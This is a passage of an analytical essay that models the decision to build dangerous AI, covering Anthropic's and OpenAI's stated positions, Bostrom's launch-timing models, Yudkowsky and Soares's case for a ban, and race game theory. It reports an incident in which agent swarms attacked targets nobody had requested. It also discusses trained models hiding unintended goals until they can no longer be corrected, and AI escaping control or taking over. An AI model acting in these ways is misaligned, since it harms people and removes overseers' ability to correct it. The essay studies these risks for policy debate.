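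Both of these reasons concern the chance that nobody goes ahead if the company stops, which is 1 − *a*. In the base case, abstaining is the better choice only if that chance is above 40 per cent, and Karnofsky clearly puts it far lower. He allows that pausing alone could be right in future, to raise the alarm or on moral grounds, and he has a private document on the circumstances that would call for it. He won't turn that document into a promise because he doubts anyone can define those circumstances in advance.

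Karnofsky also thinks that risk falls in small steps, and he rejects the view that the world must either adopt dramatically better safeguards than anyone now plans or face almost certain disaster. He thinks companies should look for the measures that reduce risk most relative to the commercial harm they cause. This is good advice for a company that has already decided to take part, since every percentage point off Q helps whatever the value of *a*. It is a much weaker reason for taking part, since a company with a safety advantage of only two points needs *a* to be above 92 per cent. To justify taking part, a company that relies on small steps must therefore be either very sure that its rivals will go ahead or confident that the steps add up to a larger advantage.

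METR's 2023 proposal had already covered the case where reckless companies keep scaling while cautious ones slow down. It allowed a company to keep scaling if it judged the risk from others' scaling unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including campaigning intensively for regulation. But the company had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using this exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe. It also had to say that the catastrophic risks, including those from its own systems, were immediate, and keep working for limits on all developers, including itself.

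Those conditions would force a company to say publicly both that Q is unacceptable and that R is worse. Karnofsky quotes the passage and says he would now tone down its wording about unacceptable and immediate risk, since he no longer expects the evidence to be clear enough to support it. Under version 3.0, if Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk system, it has to explain in a Risk Report how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting an unacceptable risk would cause nearly as much alarm as a pause would.

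### From keeping up to slowing down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, changed part of this position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for companies to improve AI's capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

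In 2023 he saw little sense in a pause, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares safety work on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show how things go wrong, so he now believes that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. The simple choice between taking part and abstaining leaves out this option, in which everyone still goes ahead, but more slowly and with a lower Q.

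Amodei therefore no longer accepts that the least careful developers must set the pace, but he still holds that stopping altogether would fail. He writes that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. The lost benefits are a reason to think N is low. The authoritarian powers affect both *a*, because he expects them to go ahead, and R, because he thinks the result would be worse if they did. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insists any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips.

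His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed to only one of them without waiting for others. It promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they could check whether it followed its own safety rules. The other two steps were common standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, with government help where the law requires it, and then an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. The slowdown still depended on other people, much as it had in February.

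Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, and this time Anthropic gave up some speed on its own. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company put off training its next model by at least that long and will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. This delay is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the February argument, on which any time a careful developer gives up goes to a careless one, though it is far from a promise to stop until the risk is acceptable.

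Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that Q is below R more directly than Anthropic had in the constitution. He says the chance of disaster depends on how people build AI, and he rejects the picture of it as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He says the theory behind Anthropic was that its existence could reduce the overall risk, because other companies would copy its safety methods and compete with it for staff who care about them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He reports from his own experience, without giving figures, that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He also admits that Anthropic has more influence when it is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Its commercial success therefore pushes Q both down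 and up.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" is a claim about *a*, while "undesirable" is partly about N, since he expects great benefits from AI, and partly about who would build it otherwise. His last reason is that he believes AI can be built safely, and he adds in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The expected value rule does not require stopping in that case. If others are certain to go ahead, the rule favours taking part even in a project that is nearly always fatal, as long as our involvement makes it slightly less so. Amodei's remark implies that Anthropic would stop at some level of Q, whatever R is. The promise the company had withdrawn in February was based on the same principle. He does not say what the level is or who would decide that it had been reached.

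Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, disputes this. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. If he is right, Q cannot get close to zero while *a* stays close to 1, because whoever is racing cannot slow down for that long. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is fair about the size of the reduction, because Amodei gives plausible ways a company could lower the risk but does not estimate how much these have lowered it or could lower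 it.

OpenAI published its own statement the same day. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that it was titled "People must remain in control of the future" and written by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president. They propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which developers could relax as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each agreed level of capability, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. For the first level, that would mainly mean showing that people can still monitor what the model is doing. The levels would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Altman admitted that limits were "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

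*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the proposal builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI had already suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier AI capability.

In the new statement, OpenAI gives up the assumption that superintelligence is worth building on any terms. It would rather never build it than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control over its own future. In the calculation, loss of control therefore counts as a catastrophe, and N ranks above it. OpenAI keeps the premise that it is imperative to continue building smarter AI, and it wants companies and countries to go on competing while they agree on common standards.

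OpenAI's pledge compares building superintelligence badly with not building it at all. The argument for taking part compares building it badly with somebody else building it worse, and OpenAI does not say what it would do in that case. Taken literally, the pledge would still apply, and the company would stop where the expected value rule might favor continuing. OpenAI also says every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment. If they all kept it, *a* would be close to zero for any project that gave up human control. For now, OpenAI says it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models at what it calls a real competitive cost.

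## The case for taking the risk because waiting also kills

Anthropic's case for building dangerous AI depends on what its rivals would do, but Nick Bostrom offers a reason that would apply even without rivals. The unavoidable catastrophe in his argument is the death of everyone now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and the rest of us will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. A superintelligence that did what we wanted might bring that change.

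In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient today, but without it the disease will kill them fairly soon, and if the surgery succeeds they gain many years. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, which people who want to stop AI development often make, because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe.

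Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. On this view, human extinction is bad because it would kill eight billion people, and the loss of all later generations doesn't make it worse. He leaves the view that also counts future people for later work.

### Forty years against 1,400

The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

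(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

The general formula also allows for life getting better. If people die at a constant yearly rate m, they live 1/m more years on average. Let m₀ and m₁ be the death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is then better when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

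If life after the launch were twice as good as now, the limit would rise only from 97.1 to 98.6 per cent, because the extra years already make it high. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if those 60 years were twice as good.

The argument also depends on everyone receiving the treatment. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader asked what would happen if only billionaires received it. If one person in a hundred lived 1,400 years and the others still had 40, the average would be under 54 years and the limit on acceptable risk would drop to about 25 per cent.

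On the scale used earlier for N, the value of the open future, never launching superintelligence is worth 40/1,400, or about 0.03. Almost any launch is worth more than that, so *a*, the probability that others go ahead if we abstain, doesn't affect the decision. But if nobody launches today, somebody can still launch later, when it may be safer. That possibility can raise N above the value of launching now, and then *a* matters again.

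### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model lets safety research reduce the risk while people wait. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Suppose that the risk x falls at a proportional rate k, which is about 0.105 if it falls by 10 per cent a year. Measured as a share of a 1,400-year life, another year of waiting gains k × x from the safer launch and m₁ from the ordinary year lived in the meantime. It costs m₀ × (1 − x), because those who die first lose their chance of a long life. The gain and the cost are equal when

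x = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

It is best to wait until the risk has fallen to this level and then launch. The starting risk affects how long that takes, but not the level. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the waiting times below, and the last column follows from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years | 69% |
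| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 1.0% |

The paper prints 14.3 years where the table has 31.4. A reader who reprogrammed the model found the error, and the correction matches the formula.

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, people gain little by waiting and many die in the meantime. If it falls by 90 per cent a year, the launch is safe enough within two years. The longest waits are justified when progress falls between these rates, or when the starting risk is extreme.

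If the starting risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, launching now is worth 0.50 of a 1,400-year life and waiting 9.4 years is worth 0.65. A company that could launch today should therefore wait if it expects everyone else to wait too. Even on Bostrom's assumptions, a company may need to show that its rivals would not wait in order to justify launching early.

The model probably exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everyone the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which produces the right average of 40 more years of life but puts too many deaths in the early years. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. At that rate, the formula makes waiting the better choice until the risk falls to about 6 per cent. If the risk started at 20 per cent and fell by 10 per cent a year, the wait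 would be about eleven years instead of eight months. The death rate would rise as people now alive aged, but not by enough to bring the wait back down to eight months.

### Discounting and risk aversion

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Applying a discount rate of 3 per cent a year to reflect this weakens the argument, because most of the 1,400 years are far away. At that rate, the years people can expect without superintelligence are worth about 18 present years, and the years they can expect with it are worth about 33. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97 to 44 per cent.

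The best waiting time also grows, especially when safety research is slow. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best choice changes from launching now to waiting 29 years. If the risk starts at 80 per cent, the best wait is 76 years, by which time most people now alive would be dead.

If life after the launch is much better than life now, impatience (a higher discount rate) can favour launching sooner, because people want the better life to begin. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. If life is twice as good after the launch, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent shortens the best wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years. If life is no better afterwards, the same increase lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years.

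Bostrom also considers people who would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He models them by giving each extra year of life less value than the one before. In the same example, with a 3 per cent discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, this lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years. They would still launch at a risk of about 21 per cent.

### Pausing once the system exists

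In the models so far, safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to improve fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they fully deploy it. Before the system exists, researchers have to guess what the dangerous system will look like. Once it exists, they can test it, watch how it fails, and use its abilities in their research. Progress would later slow down because they would solve the easiest problems first.

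In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months, then at 25 per cent a year for one year, by which time it has fallen by nearly half. It then falls at 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and at 2 per cent a year after that. If the system is five years away and the risk falls by 10 per cent a year until then, the best pause after it arrives is 3.6 months if the risk today is 20 per cent, and 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent.

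These pauses end exactly when a period of fast progress ends, so they depend heavily on a schedule that Bostrom assumed and nobody has measured. We can be more confident in the general point that a month of safety work is worth more when researchers can study the dangerous system itself. Amodei gave a similar reason for seeing little sense in a pause in 2023.

If developers can also control how soon the system arrives, the best plan in many scenarios is to build it faster and then pause before launching it, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan is risky because the pause comes when launching is most tempting. A leading developer could use up its lead over competitors to pause, an option Bostrom finds relatively attractive because the pause would end by itself when they caught up. But he estimates that present leads are a few months, which might be enough for a shorter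 pause but not a longer one.

Testing can improve on a fixed launch date. In another model, the decision-makers don't know whether the risk is 1 per cent, 99 per cent or one of five levels in between. They run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, and they choose a policy for whether to launch or keep working after each result. If the system is five years away and the risk meanwhile falls by 10 per cent a year, the average pause under the best policy is less than five months for the safest systems and more than five years for the most dangerous.

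Compared with the best fixed pause, testing in that scenario lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another scenario, testing brings the launch forward by two years and slightly raises the risk, because it shows that some systems are already safe enough. Testing helps only if developers will delay the launch after a bad result.

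The case for hurrying is also weaker if ordinary medicine can slow ageing. In one scenario, Bostrom supposes that the system already exists and that a medical breakthrough has just cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. The breakthrough lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the starting risk is 50 per cent, and from 6.3 to nearly 25 years if it is 95 per cent. He agreed in the online discussion that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so he leaves open how unavoidable death is without superintelligence.

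People would also disagree about the best date. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an earlier launch would be better for them. Giving extra weight to the worst off would also make the best date for society earlier. A person who thinks that 70 years make a full life, and that further years add little, would prefer to wait longer. Bostrom replies that old age looks unattractive mainly because of the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

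Bostrom is not arguing against every pause, but he worries that governments may handle one badly. A pause could come too early and discredit later ones, push the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or become permanent. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving in the meantime, so that AI would advance dangerously fast when the pause ended.

### Counting humanity's survival

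The answer changes greatly if the aim is for humanity to survive, whether or not the people now alive do. Bostrom mentions a 2021 model by Damon Binder that compares the one-off risk of launching superintelligence with the background risk of extinction while we wait. Binder assumes that a safe superintelligence would end the background risk. The best time to launch is then when the annual percentage growth in the probability of a safe launch equals the annual background risk of extinction.

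Suppose background dangers have a yearly chance h of causing extinction, and the risk of launching falls at the rate k. The probability of a safe launch is 1 − x, and it grows at a proportional rate of k × x / (1 − x). Setting this equal to h gives

x = h / (h + k)

This formula is almost the same as Bostrom's, but it uses the yearly chance that humanity dies out instead of the yearly chance that a person dies. The chance of extinction is far smaller, so it is worth waiting much longer. The table assumes a launch risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year.

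| Danger while waiting | Yearly rate | Risk at which to launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person dies, at Bostrom's assumed rate | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| A person dies, at the present world rate | 0.8% | 6% | 11 years |
| Humanity dies out | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| Humanity dies out, if the danger is ten times smaller | 0.01% | 0.1% | 51 years |

If the background danger never goes away, even someone who cares only about humanity's survival should launch eventually. But they would wait decades where Bostrom's model favours waiting months.

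In an earlier paper, "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom himself showed that when future people count, even a very long delay in developing technology can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose only 1 per cent of that future. Reducing the risk of extinction by a little more than 1 percentage point would make up for the loss. This calculation assumes that humanity would survive the delay, which Binder's model does not assume.

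Some people who give weight to future generations favour moving faster. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress usually makes long-term survival more likely. Their first reason is that some levels of technology are dangerous to live with, and faster progress gets us through them sooner. If a dangerous period lasts 50 years at a risk of 0.2 per cent a year, the total risk is nearly 10 per cent. Getting through it in 25 years, at the same annual risk, reduces the total to about 5 per cent.

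Their second reason is that richer societies spend more on safety until the risk fades, an argument Thorstad criticised in an earlier version. In their example, the yearly risk today is 0.1 per cent and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because we would skip ten years of danger.

This supports faster progress in general, but offers much less support for launching a superintelligence early. When each new technology poses a one-off risk, faster progress may leave the total risk unchanged, reduce it or increase it, depending on how the risks combine. A launch that might kill everyone is mainly a one-off risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that safety technology speeds up too and that governments respond well. They give an example in which safety improves on a fixed timetable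 while dangerous technology speeds up, making an avoidable catastrophe certain. Companies that race to build more capable AI while safety research lags are closer to that example.

Economists also ask how much risk people should accept to become richer. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers AI that speeds up economic growth but could cause extinction, and asks when society should stop using it. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

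To see why, suppose a simpler gamble in which AI would either make everyone a thousand times richer or kill everyone. Suppose also that people value a year of life at four times a year's consumption, about the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner use. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, the gamble is worth taking at any risk below about 63 per cent. Economists use a number called gamma to measure how fast extra consumption loses value, and in that case gamma is 1. The limit falls to 20 per cent if gamma is 2, and to 11 per cent if it is 3. Making people richer still would hardly raise the last two limits, because in those cases there is a ceiling on how much wellbeing consumption can provide.

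Unlike extra wealth, each extra year of life can be about as good as the last. Jones found that the total risk worth accepting is much higher if AI also reduces deaths. The strongest reason for people now alive to gamble on superintelligence is therefore that it might let them live much longer, while greater wealth adds comparatively little.

### Objections to counting only people now alive

The most common objection to Bostrom's argument is that almost everyone cares what happens after they die. Parents want their children to have children, and many people would be horrified to learn that humanity was about to end, even if everyone now alive could finish a happy life first. Bostrom replied in the online discussion that he thinks the person-affecting view may be one part of a more complicated ethical view, not the whole truth, and that he wanted to see what it implied. He added that governments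 spend far more on people alive today than on future generations. But people can care less about future generations than about themselves and still not want to risk extinction for their own benefit.

Even a modest concern for later generations lengthens the wait in the simple timing model. One reader recalculated the model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their expected years for those generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, they would wait eleven years instead of eight months, and would expect about 1,008 years of life instead of 1,120. The risk at launch would be about 6 per cent instead of 19.

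In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of arguing for haste while leaving himself a way to deny responsibility, since he can tell critics that he was only working out what one ethical view implies. Häggström also thinks that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey, and he objects that Bostrom never mentions their consent. His complaint about the presentation has some force, because Bostrom writes without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison, which is true only if we leave out people not yet born. But Bostrom does state this limit early on, and he says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

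Another critic in the discussion attacks the 97 per cent figure by citing a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple model therefore treats a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second deal monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the first is even worse, because it would probably leave nobody to have descendants.

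Bostrom replied that the figure shows only that, on the model's assumptions, launching at any risk below it would raise life expectancy. He never meant it as a recommendation. The simple model leaves out how the benefits are distributed and the possibility that extra years become less valuable, which is why he built others. He also thinks there may be a moral difference between deliberately killing a random part of the population and allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected results are the same. And people who care about equality may object to a deal in which some die so that others can live for centuries.

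The reply is fair about the 97 per cent, although the misreading is easy to make because the paper's table of limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". It is less convincing for the timing models, which do compare launch dates and in which launching at a high risk can still be the best choice. The critic's example is a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 5 per cent a year. In the simple timing model, the best time to launch is then after about nine years, when the risk of killing everyone is still 32 per cent, although a few more decades of safety work would bring it close to zero.

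## The case for refusing and stopping everyone

Anthropic takes as given the probability that others will build powerful AI, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think people should work to reduce that probability. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whoever made it. If they are right, the proper response to "it is coming anyway" is to prevent anyone from building it.

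### Why a careful builder might not help

Developers train a modern AI model by rewarding behaviour they like rather than by writing in its goals, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. A model that aims to help people and one that aims for high ratings might act alike throughout training, then very differently once nobody could correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce goals that nobody intended. A superintelligence with almost any goal would have a use for the resources people live on, so it could have reason to kill people even if it did not hate them.

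Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that tests on weaker models show how a superintelligence will behave, and they think nobody would get a second try. So even though a careful company would run more tests than a careless one, they think Q, the risk with a careful company, is almost as high as R, the risk without it. The company then gains very little by taking part, which is why the threshold for a nearly fatal project came out at 94 per cent.

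They therefore want a treaty that halts work on more capable AI everywhere. Its members would move the most powerful AI chips to places that international inspectors can monitor. They suggest a very low limit for unmonitored chips, eight of the best chips of 2024. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient ways of building AI, since better methods would let people train dangerous models on fewer chips. If a country built an unmonitored data centre and ignored all warnings, the others would have to be ready to destroy the data centre, even if that country had nuclear weapons.

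Many people who worry about superintelligence are less certain than this. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) share the concern about unintended goals but don't think disaster is inevitable. They cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI is a large threat to humanity's existence or that it is no threat at all.

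### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's case for stopping does not depend on disaster being nearly certain. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. On 8 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and neither was acting responsibly.

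His description of Anthropic's reasoning is close to the company's own. In the posts that NDTV quotes, he says people there understand the stakes well, but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He thought private companies should not be making this decision alone, and that the safety work was inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*), though he did not call the work fake.

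Coxon also wrote that entering the race should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". The expected value rule does not always require that much, and in the base case a company needs to be only 60 per cent sure that others would go ahead. But a race might end in many ways, including a treaty, a national law, a public revolt and a joint pause after an accident. If five independent ways each had a one in ten chance of working, the chance that all of them would fail would be 59 per cent, just below the threshold. In practice the five would not be independent, because a government hostile to regulation could block several at once, so the chance that they all fail is probably higher. Even so, a company has to consider them together before it can say that the race is unavoidable, because someone who considered them one at a time would dismiss every one.

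Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied the next day that Coxon was correct. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend.) He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He thought the risk from present models was low but worried about what would happen once AI improved itself.

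Hubinger stayed and Coxon left, though they broadly agree about the danger. Hubinger's figure can't show which of them is right, because it is an estimate of the total risk. Someone could accept it and think either that Anthropic had lowered the risk from 15 per cent or that it had raised it from 5. The admission that there is no plan is more damaging, because it suggests that if Q is well below R, most of the difference has to come from safety methods that Anthropic hasn't found yet.

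### How expecting a race can start one

A state that expects its rival to race has a reason to race too, and by racing it gives the rival the same reason. Each can then cite the other as proof that the race was coming anyway. The physicist Max Tegmark makes this argument in *The Hopium Wars* against a strategy Amodei had supported, in which democracies develop AI quickly to gain a lead over their adversaries. Tegmark thinks that if the West does this, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls the result a suicide race because both sides lose if either builds an AI it can't control. His argument assumes that powerful AI will arrive before anyone knows how to control it. If the winner could control it, the contest would be an ordinary arms race, and winning might be worth a good deal.

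We can use the model by Roussel and colleagues to calculate when an expectation of this kind starts a race between its two states. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of what it has built. A safe win is worth 1 and, if the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. Loss of control harms each state by an amount C. Suppose the states are evenly matched and C is 3, so losing control is three times as bad as winning is good. At the paper's lower setting for technological uncertainty, racing against a state that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. The formulas then give these expected payoffs.

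| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We pause | 0.500 | −0.185 |
| We race | 0.327 | −0.025 |

Each state does better by pausing if its rival pauses and by racing if its rival races. A state that isn't sure what its rival will do should race if it puts the chance of the rival racing above about 52 per cent. If both states put that chance at 60 per cent, both race, as each thought likely, and each has an expected payoff of −0.025. If both put it at 40 per cent, both pause, and each has an expected payoff of 0.500. The technology and the aims of both states are the same in the two cases. If C were 5, each state would race only if it were about 80 per cent sure that the other would, so a greater fear of losing control makes the pause more stable.

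### When a state would rather pause

Each state has two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, the state pauses if its rival pauses, and above the higher one, it pauses even if its rival races. For evenly matched states, the formulas give these values at the three settings that Roussel and colleagues map.

| | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.59 | 8.86 |
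| Winner takes all, more uncertainty about building superintelligence | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Smaller advantage for the winner, low uncertainty | 0.81 | 5.91 |

Below the lower threshold, both states race (the paper calls this Preemption). Above the higher one, both pause (Safe Harmony). Between the two (Trust), the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other. More uncertainty makes a pause easier because cutting corners then raises the chance of winning by less. Reducing the winner's advantage also helps, so an agreement to share the benefits of AI could make a pause more stable even though it limits nobody's research.

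A gap in capability creates the fourth situation, Subversion. Suppose the frontrunner has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both states make the same choice. Once C is above about 1, it will pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard has a 33 per cent chance of winning if it races while the frontrunner pauses, but only a 10 per cent chance if it pauses too, so it keeps racing until C reaches about 3.7. With C at 3, therefore, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. In the model, the frontrunner's pause still lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both race, because the state that races usually loses.

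That result depends on the model's definition of a pause. A state that pauses takes every safety precaution but can still win, which is closer to careful development than to a ban. Under a real halt nobody would win, and a state that broke it alone would face no competition. To deter a state from breaking the halt, C would have to be above 2.3 if the halt were worth 0.5 to each state, halfway between losing and winning, and above 5.7 if it were worth no more than losing. The model also assumes that both states always do better if both pause than if both race, so it leaves out the companies Karnofsky describes, which would turn down even a joint pause.

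Roussel and colleagues believe that fear of losing control is growing. More than 30,000 people signed a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks of AI at Bletchley Park that November. By May 2024, ten countries and the European Union had agreed to link their AI safety institutes. But none of these steps required a government to give up an advantage. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has since declared that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern for alignment. Public alarm changes C only if it reaches the decision-makers, because C is whatever they think it is.

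### Why a race is dangerous even for a country that expects to win

Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States and China both have a vital interest in avoiding a race, because it exposes each to three risks: it could lose the race, the race could provoke a war, or either side could lose control of its AI, which would be a disaster for both.

A race makes war more likely partly because neither side can measure how capable the other's AI is, the way it can photograph the other's missiles, so both may believe they would win. If one side's AI began to improve itself quickly, the other might attack before falling hopelessly behind. To react faster, governments might hand more nuclear decisions to machines. Rendall and colleagues also see reasons for doubt. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over an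 activity that looks harmless. But whatever risk of nuclear war our entry adds belongs in Q, along with the risk from rivals who cut their testing.

Supporters of racing also appeal to safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a clear American lead would leave time to slow down at the dangerous moment and work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China wouldn't attack before the United States got that far, and that Washington would use its lead to work on safety. An American monopoly could also give power to a dictator at home. The plan isn't impossible, but a lead makes AI safer only if the people who hold it are willing to give some of it up.

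They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they quote Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that people associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the race story. The evidence is mixed. In October 2025 the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. China's public actions also cannot rule out a secret programme. But if China isn't racing yet, the self-fulfilling part of the argument matters most, because an American sprint could bring about the rival programme that was supposed to justify it.

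Rendall and colleagues are nevertheless unsure about a ban. They put more hope in shared safety research, since no country wants its rivals to lose control of their AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country could share an alignment method in the same way, which would also show that it did not want a race.

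### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. In the institute's own polling, 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable.

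The British bill is stricter because its ban has no such end point. ControlAI, a campaign group, drafted the bill, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on the day Coxon resigned. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can displace, evade or disable the human authorities. This avoids an argument about how to measure intelligence, but nobody could be sure that a system met the definition until it was already dangerous. The bill therefore also lets the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to building superintelligence.

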